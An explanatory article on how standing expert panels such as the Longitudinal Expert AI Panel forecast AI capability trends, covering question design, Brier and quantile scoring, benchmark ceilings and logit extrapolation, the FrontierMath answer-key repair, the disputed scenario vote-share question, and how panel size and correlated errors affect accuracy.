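# Standing expert panels for forecasting AI capability trends: design and accuracy

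## What a standing forecasting panel is and how its forecasts are scored

A standing forecasting panel is a group of people whom an organiser keeps together for years and questions on a fixed timetable. Members answer separately, giving numbers, often probabilities, and written reasons. The organiser then combines their answers into a single number or distribution, called the pooled forecast. Economists have run such panels on inflation and output since 1968, but panels on artificial intelligence are much newer. The Forecasting Research Institute opened the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP as the first continuous panel survey of AI experts.

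Four features define a standing panel. First, the organiser polls members on a fixed timetable. Polling experts whenever a new model makes headlines would produce answers influenced by the headlines and hard to compare with those from a quiet month. Second, the organiser maintains the membership, replacing people who leave and recruiting from several fields and employers so that the panel does not simply reflect the outlook of one profession. Third, members must give a rationale (the written reasons for a forecast), especially when their number differs from the group's or from a measured trend. Fourth, every wave (a round of questions put to the panel) ends in a pooled result.

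### Surveys, tournaments, markets and committees

Several other ways of collecting expert opinion resemble a standing panel but lack one or more of these features. The best-known survey of AI researchers comes from the research group AI Impacts, which has run four rounds since 2016. For the latest, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. The median respondent's date for a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2042 in the December 2024 round. Some of that shift may come from people changing their minds and some from different people answering, and the two are hard to separate in a survey that draws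 its invitations from recent papers.

A standing panel can track how individual members change their forecasts. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a LEAP question from the previous summer about how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a scale that ranks technologies by their impact. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. (A superforecaster is a person selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.) The average rose in both groups, but 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% raised theirs by more than a point, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. Surveying two separate samples could have shown the rise in the average but not how many people moved in each direction.

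A panel can be questioned repeatedly without being a standing panel. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri et al., 2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which members answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The rounds served to refine one set of ratings, and the study then ended.

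A tournament also ends, and its main product is a ranking of forecasters. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists forecast long-term dangers between June and October 2022, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive argument. The organisers later scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes. (Resolution means settling what the correct answer to a forecasting question was, by rules stated beforehand.)

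In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. The price changes whenever someone trades rather than on a schedule, and traders can profit without explaining their reasoning. The organiser must choose how trades set the price. *Crowd Prediction Systems*, an experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, compared markets in which traders match one another's offers with markets in which an automated dealer quotes prices by a formula. It found that the markets with an automated dealer were more accurate.

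A committee that negotiates a text is even less like a forecasting panel. Government delegates approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, until the wording is acceptable to all of them. In forecasting, a "consensus" can be a number that software computes from the members' forecasts, possibly one that no member holds. For example, on the RAND Forecasting Initiative, an online forecasting platform, the page *Will Russia invade Estonia, Latvia, and/or Lithuania before 1 April 2027?* shows one member's forecast of 9% beside a "current consensus" of 6%. In 2025 the institute asked LEAP's experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems (seven famous problems in mathematics, one of them solved at the time) by 2040. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and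 another quarter below 30%, so half the panel was more than 20 percentage points away from the figure that journalists would call the expert consensus.

### From Delphi to LEAP

The design draws on two older sources. Anonymity, feedback and the exchange of reasons come from the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, developed in the 1950s. They wanted to collect judgements from military and technical experts without the pressures of a meeting, where rank and eloquence count for too much. The fixed timetable comes from a quarterly survey of professional forecasters of the US economy, which the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research began in 1968. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990, and it is now called the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Its decades of dated forecasts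 let researchers study how a panel errs over time.

LEAP applies this arrangement to AI. By the end of its third wave, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, and it reports the three groups separately. It reweights the experts' answers to match the pool it invited. It sends out a wave of five or six questions roughly every month. Early waves covered general progress, science and adoption. Later ones have covered robotics, AI research and development, and catastrophes, the last in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute plans to continue for at least three years and to repeat certain questions annually.

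Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, about $167 a survey, and superforecasters earn half that. Members can also win prizes for accuracy and separate prizes for the best rationales. Human and AI judges score the rationales by criteria that the institute keeps private so that members cannot tailor their rationales to them. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. That is more effort than most polls get, but an expert who spends 44 minutes on five or six forecasts with reasons has less than ten minutes for each.

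Another, smaller AI panel is starting up. Q16 PBC (2026), the company behind a project named Frontier Watch, has advertised for volunteers to assess global AI capability every quarter, with the first full cycle in October 2026. It bars employees of the laboratories being assessed. Like a standing forecasting panel, the project repeats on a regular schedule and pools its members' judgments. But its members assess how capable AI is now, so their judgments can't be checked against later events in the same way as forecasts.

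### What an AI capability trend is

LEAP's questions cover investment, adoption and social effects as well as capability. A capability trend is a narrower subject. It is a series of measurements over time of what the best AI systems can do, and it takes one of three forms.

The most common forecasting target is the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to test AI systems. In LEAP's first wave, panel members forecast the highest score that any model would reach on FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems, by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. With the question, members saw the best result to date, 19% in April 2025. Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so they must level off as systems approach that limit, even if the systems' abilities keep improving.

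A time horizon has no such ceiling. It is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the series that LEAP uses. The same system has a much shorter time horizon at 80% than at 50%, so a forecast that omits the rate is ambiguous.

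A composite index combines several benchmarks into one number. LEAP's third wave included a simple one, the average score of the best models across FrontierMath, a software engineering benchmark and an abstract reasoning benchmark. Averaging reduces the effect of a fault in any single test, but a jump in one component can be mistaken for general progress.

### Scoring a probability and a range

A scoring rule measures accuracy, or how close forecasts are to outcomes. LEAP scores probability forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The median expert's forecast on the Millennium Prize question was 60%, which would score (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens by 2040 and 0.6² = 0.36 if it does not. A forecast of 81% would score about 0.04 or 0.66.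 An expert who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time.

Squaring the error has a useful consequence. Suppose a member believes the probability to be q and reports p. The score the member should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when p equals q. A member who wants the best expected score therefore has to report an honest belief, and a scoring rule with this property is called "proper". This incentive can disappear when the organiser awards prizes based on scores. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that if only the top few win anything, a member may do better by exaggerating, because an extreme forecast that proves correct scores better than more moderate ones.

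Published Brier scores come on two scales. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives 0.32 for a forecaster who is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time, which sums the squared errors on "yes" and "no". The same forecaster scores 0.16 on the scale used here.

The same example shows how accuracy differs from calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The forecaster who says 80% is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who says 93% and is right 93% of the time is also perfectly calibrated, but gets a better score of about 0.07 because those forecasts distinguish more sharply between what will happen and what will not. Measuring calibration requires many resolved questions. A single event that happens after a forecast of 60% is no evidence of good or bad calibration.

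Most capability questions ask for an amount. For these, LEAP collects quantile forecasts, which are values that the member thinks the outcome will fall below with a stated probability, typically 25%, 50% and 75%. If the outcome is above the forecast, the loss is the distance between them times the quantile's probability. If it is below, the loss is the distance times one minus that probability. A 25% value is therefore penalized three times as much per unit for being too high as for being too low, while a 75% value is penalized three times as much for being too low.

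Consider LEAP's question about the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system will have reached by the end of 2026. The experts' median answer was 3.4 hours. Give an imaginary member that middle value, with 2.5 and 5 hours on either side of it, and score the three against two possible outcomes:

| Quantile | Forecast | Loss if the outcome is 4 hours | Loss if the outcome is 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
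| 25% | 2.5 hours | 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 | 0.25 × 3.5 = 0.875 |
| 50% | 3.4 hours | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.300 | 0.5 × 2.6 = 1.300 |
| 75% | 5 hours | 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.250 | 0.75 × 1.0 = 0.750 |
| Total | | 0.925 | 2.925 |

If the outcome is 4 hours, it falls inside the member's range and the loss is small. If it is 6 hours, all three values are too low and the loss is three times as large. These totals are in hours, so the institute rescales scores before awarding prizes so that it can compare questions measured in hours, dollars and percentages.

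Bias is error that runs in the same direction across many forecasts, and adding members to a panel does not reduce the bias they share. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part b and an independent individual part with variance s². The average of n members' forecasts then has an expected squared error of b² + s²/n. With several hundred members, s²/n is close to zero, but b² is unchanged.

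This is a current concern for AI forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and concluded that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all underestimated the pace of progress. But one miss is not enough to establish a bias. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI describes a benchmark on which forecasters overestimated progress, and says the miss may have been due to chance.

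### Three kinds of deviation

People who run panels speak of a forecast "deviating" in three senses, and only one of them has to do with being wrong.

A member can disagree with the group, like the forecaster who gave 9% when the computed consensus was 6%. The organiser knows the size of this gap as soon as the answers are in, and can ask the member to explain it. The gap doesn't show who is right, because the member may have misread the question or may know something the others do not.

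A forecast can also deviate from a trend baseline, the figure that results from continuing a measured trend by a stated rule. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in LEAP's early waves the median expert predicted that white-collar employment in the United States would grow by 2% by 2030, while extrapolating the trend gave 6.8%. The experts presumably expected AI to slow the growth. The size of such a gap depends on the rule. When the time-horizon question opened on 20 April 2026, the record at 80% success stood at 1.5 hours. Doubling that every seven months gives about 3.4 hours at the end of the year, which matches the experts' median. Doubling it every four months gives about 6.4 hours, so the same median would be only about half the baseline. An organiser who wants reasons for departures from the baseline therefore has to publish the rule first.

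Only the gap between the forecast and the outcome measures accuracy, and it takes the longest to observe. On 8 May, three days before the wave closed, METR added a new model to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The question is about the longest horizon reached by the end of the year, so unless METR revises that result, the public's median forecast of 3 hours was already too low, but the experts' median of 3.4 hours could still prove too low or too high.

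The same forecast can have a large gap on one of the three measures and a small gap on another. A member who had answered 6 hours would have been far from the group but close to the four-month trend line, while the rest of the panel would have been close to the group but far from that line. If the year ends at 6 hours, that member will have had the best forecast, despite having the most to explain in April.

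## Fixing the questions and the timetable

The imaginary member's forecast of 6 hours can be scored only if METR still publishes a comparable time horizon at the end of the year. That isn't guaranteed, because AI benchmarks quickly become too easy for new models, and their maintainers sometimes change them while forecasts are still open. Before the first wave, the organiser therefore has to choose quantities that someone will be able to measure on the resolution date, and decide how often to ask about them.

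### Quantities that last

FrontierMath shows most of the difficulties. When the Forecasting Research Institute wrote its question in the spring of 2025, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, was adding a fourth tier of harder problems to the existing three. The institute's wording, which Murphy and colleagues print, restricts the question to the three tiers that existed in April 2025. It also commits the institute to paying Epoch or a contractor to run the leading models on the original set if Epoch alters the tasks in any way beyond adding the fourth tier. If that proves impossible, at least three evaluation specialists from outside the panel will help the institute settle the answer. They will also help if nobody has reported a score in the year before the resolution date, which could happen once models pass 90% and evaluators lose interest. The institute may adjust or throw out a score if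 there is evidence that a model trained on the problems.

The institute needed these provisions within about a year. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. Epoch released a corrected version a month later. The change log on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page shows that, of the original 300 problems in the first three tiers, 123 were corrected and five were removed.

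Under the institute's rules, the original set still counts. But a model that solves a problem correctly gets no point if the answer on file is wrong. If 30% of the problems had wrong answers on file, a perfect mathematician would score about 70%, and no AI could reach the median expert's forecast of 75% for the end of 2030. The maximum possible score may be higher, because some of the corrected problems may have had the right answer on file. Switching to the corrected set would remove this limit, but members saw a baseline from the original set when they made their forecasts.

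The institute's rules treat repairs and additions to the three tiers alike, but it would be better to separate them. Questions should be resolved on the repaired test, since repairs bring it closer to what members thought they were forecasting, but should exclude new, harder problems, which change what is being measured. In either case, the organiser should have the same models run on both versions and publish both scores. Scores on the 172 problems Epoch left untouched would also be comparable before and after the repair, although those problems may be easier or harder than the rest.

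Cleaning members' answers can also rely on the assumption that the test will not change. The institute raised any FrontierMath forecast below 19% to 19%, reasoning that the best score to date cannot get worse. That is true of a frozen test, but a corrected answer key or a disqualified result can lower a record.

A score also depends on how the evaluator runs the test. Epoch lets the model run Python code, forces it to answer once it has used 660,000 tokens (short pieces of text), and stops it at a million. A developer that allows more tokens could report a higher score for the same model, so the question has to name whose measurement counts, as LEAP's does by naming Epoch. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which is a good reason to include a rule about training on the problems.

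Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but the tasks used to estimate them have a maximum length. METR fits a curve to an AI system's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. Once a system completes nearly all of the longest tasks, that crossing lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve. Asking about the shorter 80% horizon rather than the 50% one postpones the problem. Asking for a date instead of a length also helps. In LEAP's eighth wave, the institute asked when a system would reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks. A measurement of "at least ten hours" would settle that question but not one about the exact length.

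Faulty background information can do as much damage as a faulty test. In LEAP's third wave, members forecast the share of US work hours in which people would use generative AI, and the institute showed them a baseline of 2% from a study. A later version of that study gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert's forecast of 18% for 2030 was nine times the baseline members saw, but only a little more than four times the revised midpoint. In another question, a table of blue-collar jobs showed a total of 4,530,000, but the occupations listed add up to 4,178,000. The institute also dropped a question about AI in schools from its analysis because members had read it in opposing ways, even though its staff vet questions extensively. An organiser can catch some of these faults by asking a few people outside the panel to explain each question in their own words.

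### Extrapolating scores with a ceiling

To draw a trend baseline for a benchmark, the organiser has to extrapolate scores that cannot exceed 100%. Percentage points are a poor unit for this because a two-point gain removes only 4% of a system's errors when it moves from 50% to 52%, but two thirds of them when it moves from 97% to 99%. Growth rates are no better, since a score of 60% cannot double.

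The usual remedy is to extrapolate on the logit scale. The logit of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds that the system solves a problem. On this scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is a step of about 0.7, while a rise from 10% to 12% is a step of only 0.2. The rise from 2% to 4% represents nearly as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, a step of about 0.8, even though it looks negligible on an ordinary chart.

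Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 10% to 20% in a year. The table continues that trend by adding ten points a year, by doubling the score each year, and by adding 0.81 a year on the logit scale and converting back to a percentage:

| Year | Ten points a year | Doubling | Constant logit step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 40% | 36% |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | 56% |
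| 4 | 50% | 160% | 74% |
| 5 | 60% | 320% | 87% |

Doubling gives an impossible figure by year 4. Adding ten points a year stays possible until year 9, but for most of that time it falls well below the logit line. A member who forecasts 74% for year 4 is far above the ten-point baseline but exactly on the logit line. If the organiser demands reasons for departures from the trend, the choice of baseline determines whether that member has to give any.

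There is also a theoretical argument for the logit scale. Suppose a system's chance of solving a problem is an S-shaped logistic function of the gap between its ability and the problem's difficulty. If all the problems are equally hard and ability grows steadily, the logit of the score rises in a straight line. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard problems, so the line is only approximately straight. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3-mini solved 15.6% of the problems in FrontierMath's first tier but 5.8% of those in its third.

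The method works badly near zero. On a test of 300 problems, a score of 2% means six solved, and chance alone gives that score a standard error of about 0.4 on the logit scale, more than half the step from 2% to 4%. A score of zero has no logit. The method also gives misleading results if faulty problems put the real ceiling below 100%. If the ceiling is 70%, the organiser should use ln(p/(0.7 − p)). On that scale a score of 60% is at 1.8 rather than 0.4, which correctly shows that the benchmark is nearly exhausted.

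### The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios

Many of the most interesting questions about AI have no benchmark. In its first wave, LEAP described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days. With rapid progress, no human freelancer can outperform it. The descriptions run to several pages and also cover science, novels, household robots and many other topics.

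The institute wanted a question that it could score, so it asked members "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match, rather than how likely each scenario was. It plans to put that choice to the panel in December 2030. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%. But in the paper that it released on 10 November 2025, the institute treated this forecast of a vote share as a probability, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the world most closely resembling the rapid scenario.

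Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, criticised the question four days later, and on 20 November raised the problem of the vote share. A member should answer 30% whether they are 51% or 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario, so the answer does not reveal how sure they are. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then separated three things that the institute had confused: the chance that progress will be rapid, the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that will choose it. The institute had asked for the share, described the question in a footnote as if it were about the panel's most common choice, and reported the answer in the main text as the chance of rapid progress.

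A little algebra shows how far apart these can be. Let r be a member's probability that progress will be rapid. Let a be the share of the panel that the member expects to choose "rapid" if it is, and f the share expected to choose it if it isn't. LEAP scores estimates of this kind by squared error, so the member's best answer is the average expected share:

v = ra + (1 − r)f.

With numbers close to titotal's, a member might put the chance of rapid progress at 23%, and expect 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. That member should answer 35%. Run backwards with the same 85% and 20%, the formula turns the published answer of 23% into a believed chance of only about 5%. If the member expects nobody to choose "rapid" wrongly, the same answer implies 27%.

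Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP paper, defended the original presentation in a reply to Bouchard, arguing that asking about the panel's later judgement is an accepted way to reward forecasts that are otherwise hard to score. By the formula, his reading works if the panel will be unanimous and correct, because a is then 1, f is 0, and the expected share equals the probability. Bouchard doubted even this, using the example of an Icelandic volcano: someone who thinks an eruption 51% likely should supposedly answer that 100% of volcanologists will later report one. Under squared-error scoring, however, the best answer is 51%. The institute's reading would have been sound for an eruption, which experts could hardly dispute afterwards, but they could easily disagree about which of three long descriptions best matches the AI of 2030.

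By 2 December the institute had changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The change made the report accurate but left it unclear what members had meant by their answers. titotal quotes a superforecaster who admitted misreading the question, and thinks many others probably did too. Ezra Karger, another of the paper's authors, replied that the paper's five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence and do not depend on this question. titotal accepted that, but pointed out that few of the questions concerned AI progress in general, and that readers were especially likely to quote this one.

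Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the slow one includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, which Bouchard thought ambitious enough to pull members' expectations upwards. Murphy answered that "best matching" also covers anything slower, and that some members believed the slow scenario had already arrived. To test whether the scenarios affect the answers, the organiser would have to give randomly chosen halves of the panel different sets and compare the results. Such effects can be very large. Bouchard cites an earlier survey by the institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of rare events. Murphy considers that a special difficulty of very small probabilities, and says that LEAP is running its own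 tests of framing.

titotal's proposed repair is to ask directly for the probability of each scenario, and then to ask what the panel will say. That is worth the extra minutes. The direct answer can't be scored, but it tells readers what the experts believe, and the other answers can be scored in 2030. The organiser should also print the exact question beside every headline number. Summaries keep causing disputes: after LEAP's fifth wave, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected to the word "bullish" for superforecasters' views on when AI would beat the institute's forecasting benchmark, and argued that the full report was more nuanced than the blog post. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but readers could judge the complaint for themselves if they had the question in front of them.

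### Letting the panel settle the answer

LEAP prefers to resolve questions with published data or independent research. Where neither exists, it plans to ask members on the resolution date for their best estimate of the true value. It may also score members only against one another's answers, though no question in the first three waves relied on this. The institute labelled the scenario question "ground truth", although a vote will decide the answer.

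The main merit of using the panel is that forecasts can be scored even on things that no statistic captures. Murphy and colleagues also cite earlier research in which similar pooled expert estimates looked accurate in hindsight. Karger gives another reason, reported by titotal. If an expert named Bob will insist that progress is rapid whatever happens, his own opinion is useless as a forecast. But he may still predict his colleagues' answers well, and the organiser can reward him for that.

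Forecasters risk becoming judges of their own forecasts. Someone who predicted slow progress in 2025 can vote in 2030 that progress was slow. One vote among several hundred changes little, but many members may share the motive, and the institute intends to use a scoring method that rewards truthful votes. Shared bias is harder to remove, because if most members underrate AI, a member who notices this scores best by predicting the panel's mistaken answer. Standards may also drift, since people tend to stop being impressed by what they use every day. LEAP limits this drift by defining the scenarios against the pay and reliability of human professionals in 2025.

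The membership may also change. The scenario question describes a panel with 40% computer scientists and 10% economists, and provides for a replacement panel in those proportions if the membership changes significantly. By the third wave, 22% of the experts who had completed a survey were computer scientists and 20% were economists. This may matter little, because those groups gave similar forecasts, but a question should make clear which panel will judge the outcome.

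The problem is worse for questions that resolve further in the future. In LEAP's eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 80%, with a median date of 2050 if it happens. The answers are true probabilities, unlike those to the vote-share question. But the institute has committed to only three years of LEAP, and nobody can say who will be on the panel in 2050.

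Outside judges avoid much of this. For the Millennium Prize question, LEAP will ask five specialist mathematicians whether AI's part in a solution was original and important and probably could not have been produced without AI, and a majority will decide. But the organiser still depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute, because the question resolves "No" unless the institute credibly reports a solution. Under its prize rules, a solution must wait at least two years after publication, so a proof found in 2027 could easily miss a deadline at the end of that year. It is safest to resolve questions with a published measurement from a named body, then with outside judges applying a written test, and with the panel's own judgement only when neither is available.

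An organiser can also decide never to resolve a question. LEAP does this with its question about the size of AI's impact on society by 2040, which it considers inherently subjective. It offered $200 prizes for the most thoughtful reasons instead of prizes for accuracy. Repeating such a question on a regular timetable lets the organiser track how opinion changes, though not who was right.

### What fixed dates protect against, and what they cost

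On a fixed timetable, neither the organiser nor the members choose when forecasts are made, so the record does not over-represent dramatic moments. Fixed dates also make scores comparable. Forecasting three weeks before the resolution date is much easier than forecasting a year before, so the organiser should compare only forecasts made the same length of time before resolution.

Forecasts made on a fixed timetable can go out of date. LEAP runs a wave every month but repeats its recurring questions only once a year, so a forecast of a benchmark score can stand unrevised for twelve months, during which the record may change several times. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, lets people revise their forecasts at any time.

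Important news can come out during even a short wave. METR published its new time-horizon record three days before LEAP's eighth wave closed, so members who answered on the last weekend could use a baseline that those who answered in April did not have. LEAP keeps only each member's final answer, so the organiser of a similar panel should record when members answer and report the early and late groups separately if there is news in between. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June. Epoch released the corrected FrontierMath problems two days later.

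### How slowly forecasts move

Staleness can persist even when members have a chance to revise. The economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, devised a simple test. Let F₁ and F₂ be the panel's average forecasts of the same outcome x in two successive waves. Across many outcomes, regress the error that remains on the revision that members have just made:

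x − F₂ = α + β(F₂ − F₁) + error.

If members use all available information, β is zero, because the revision does not predict the remaining error. If β is positive, the panel has revised its forecast in the right direction but not far enough. After an upward revision, for example, the outcome tends to be higher than the new forecast.

Suppose that in each wave a random share λ of members repeat their old answers and the others switch to the best available forecast, E. The average then moves from F₁ to F₂ = λF₁ + (1 − λ)E. The revision is (1 − λ)(E − F₁), and the remaining gap, E − F₂, is λ(E − F₁). Dividing the gap by the revision gives β = λ/(1 − λ). If half the members repeat their old answers, β is 1, and the average has moved only halfway from F₁ to E. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a β of about 1.2 for inflation forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. In this model, that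 implies members update every six or seven months on average. The average can also lag when everyone revises, because each member sees different, imperfect evidence and sensibly gives it only partial weight.

If β were 1 for an AI panel, and its average forecast for a benchmark score had just risen from 50% to 60%, the organiser should expect a score of about 70%. But a coefficient estimated from inflation forecasts can't be assumed to hold for AI. Estimating one for AI requires many resolved questions that members forecast at least twice. Benchmark scores also tend to rise together, so twenty questions about the same year provide much less information than twenty independent observations would.

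LEAP's repeated question about AI's impact by 2040 gives early evidence of how much its members revise their forecasts over nine months. Members spread their probability over six levels of impact, from Level 5, as important as a leading brand of windshield wiper, to Level 10, as important as the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the mean expected level rose by 0.20 for experts, from 7.86 to 8.06, and by 0.39 for superforecasters, from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's mean rose by 0.07. The share of these experts who thought Level 8 (electricity) most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose Level 7 (credit cards) the first time and Level 8 the second.

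The superforecasters started lower and moved further, which cut their distance from the experts by about half. They may have been catching up with the evidence, but the regression can't test this because the question will never resolve. A weaker test doesn't require resolution, only repeated surveys with the same wording and enough of the same people. If members already use everything they know, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. A single rise isn't enough to show a pattern, but if the average rises again at each of the next few repeats, members were probably revising too slowly.

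### Combining fixed waves with extra ones

The AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI with its own model, works to a looser timetable. It publishes updates every few months, or sooner when it thinks the news is urgent. On 10 November 2026, less than three months after its previous forecasts, it rushed out new ones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group warned that the modelling might contain errors but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

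The biggest reason was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The group converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In August, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. Kokotajlo had also given a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, meaning roughly a system that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI. Now all the group's forecasters expected one in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

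If METR's estimate is right, readers who waited for a scheduled update would have relied on a badly outdated forecast in the meantime. But the group based a large revision mainly on one uncertain estimate, and its results depended on what else it took into account. When it kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration in November, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. When it also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the date moved later. The group called its analysis of why the model had gone wrong highly preliminary. Extra updates called at discretion will also tend to record surprises in one direction, because people rush to publish when progress is alarmingly fast but rarely announce that it is slow.

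A standing panel can get most of the speed without that bias if it fixes the triggers in advance. For example, it could ask its members the same five core capability questions every quarter. Along with their long-range forecasts, members would give 5th and 95th percentile forecasts for each measure six weeks later, halfway to the next wave. LEAP usually asks only for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which don't give reliable estimates of the tails. At the halfway date, the organiser would compare the published records with the pooled 5th and 95th percentiles.

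Calling an extra wave whenever one result falls outside its range would produce too many waves. Even with perfectly calibrated and independent forecasts, at least one of five measures would fall outside its 90% range in 41% of quarters (1 − 0.9⁵). Requiring two of the five lowers the rate to about 8%, or roughly one false alarm in three years. If all five measures always moved together, the rate would be about 10%. More frequent alarms would suggest that the panel's ranges are too narrow.

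The rule applies equally to fast and slow progress, but the organiser detects them at different times. A record can't fall while the test stays the same, so the organiser can call the extra wave as soon as two measures pass their upper values. Unexpectedly slow progress shows only at the halfway date, if records are still below the lower values.

Changes to a test need a separate trigger. If the maintainer alters more than a tenth of the problems, the organiser should ask the panel the question about that test again, using the new version and a new baseline. Epoch's repair of FrontierMath would have easily passed that threshold. Unexpected kinds of evidence, like METR's estimate of the pace of research, might set off neither trigger. For such cases, three people who neither forecast for the panel nor run it could be allowed to call one extra wave a year, provided they publish their reasons.

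An extra wave should open about a week after the news, so that others have time to check the measurement, and close a week later. It should include the affected questions and one unrelated to the news. If forecasts on the unrelated question also move, the change may reflect a general mood more than the new evidence. The regular wave still runs on its usual date, and the organiser publishes the extra results separately, so that the quarterly series contains only forecasts made on dates set in advance. At LEAP's rates, asking 339 experts two questions would cost about $20,000.

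## Choosing and replacing the members

At LEAP's rates, a panel of 339 experts costs up to $678,000 a year and a panel of 20 costs up to $40,000. The larger panel's average forecast is only slightly more accurate, because forecasters who read the same papers and charts tend to be wrong in the same direction, and averaging cancels only the errors that differ. Who joins the panel and who drops out therefore matter more than its size.

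### Why differing errors matter more than numbers

The formula given earlier for the error of an average, b² + s²/n, assumed that members' individual errors are independent. Suppose instead that member i's error is b + uᵢ, where b is still the shared bias, and uᵢ averages zero across questions and has variance s². Let r be the correlation between any two members' u's. The error of the average forecast is b plus the average of the u's, so its expected square is b² plus the variance of that average. To find the variance, add up n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², and divide by n²:

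(ns² + n(n − 1)rs²)/n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

The expected squared error of the average forecast is therefore

b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

For a benchmark question with s = 10 percentage points and r = 0.5, the part after b² is 52.5 with 20 members and 50.1 with 339, while b² stays the same. Adding members can't bring that part below rs², which is 50 here. Two members with independent errors would also get 50. Lowering the correlation helps far more. With r = 0.3, 20 members would bring the figure down to 33.5. Even if they were individually worse forecasters, with s = 12, the figure would be 48.2, still lower than for the panel of 339.

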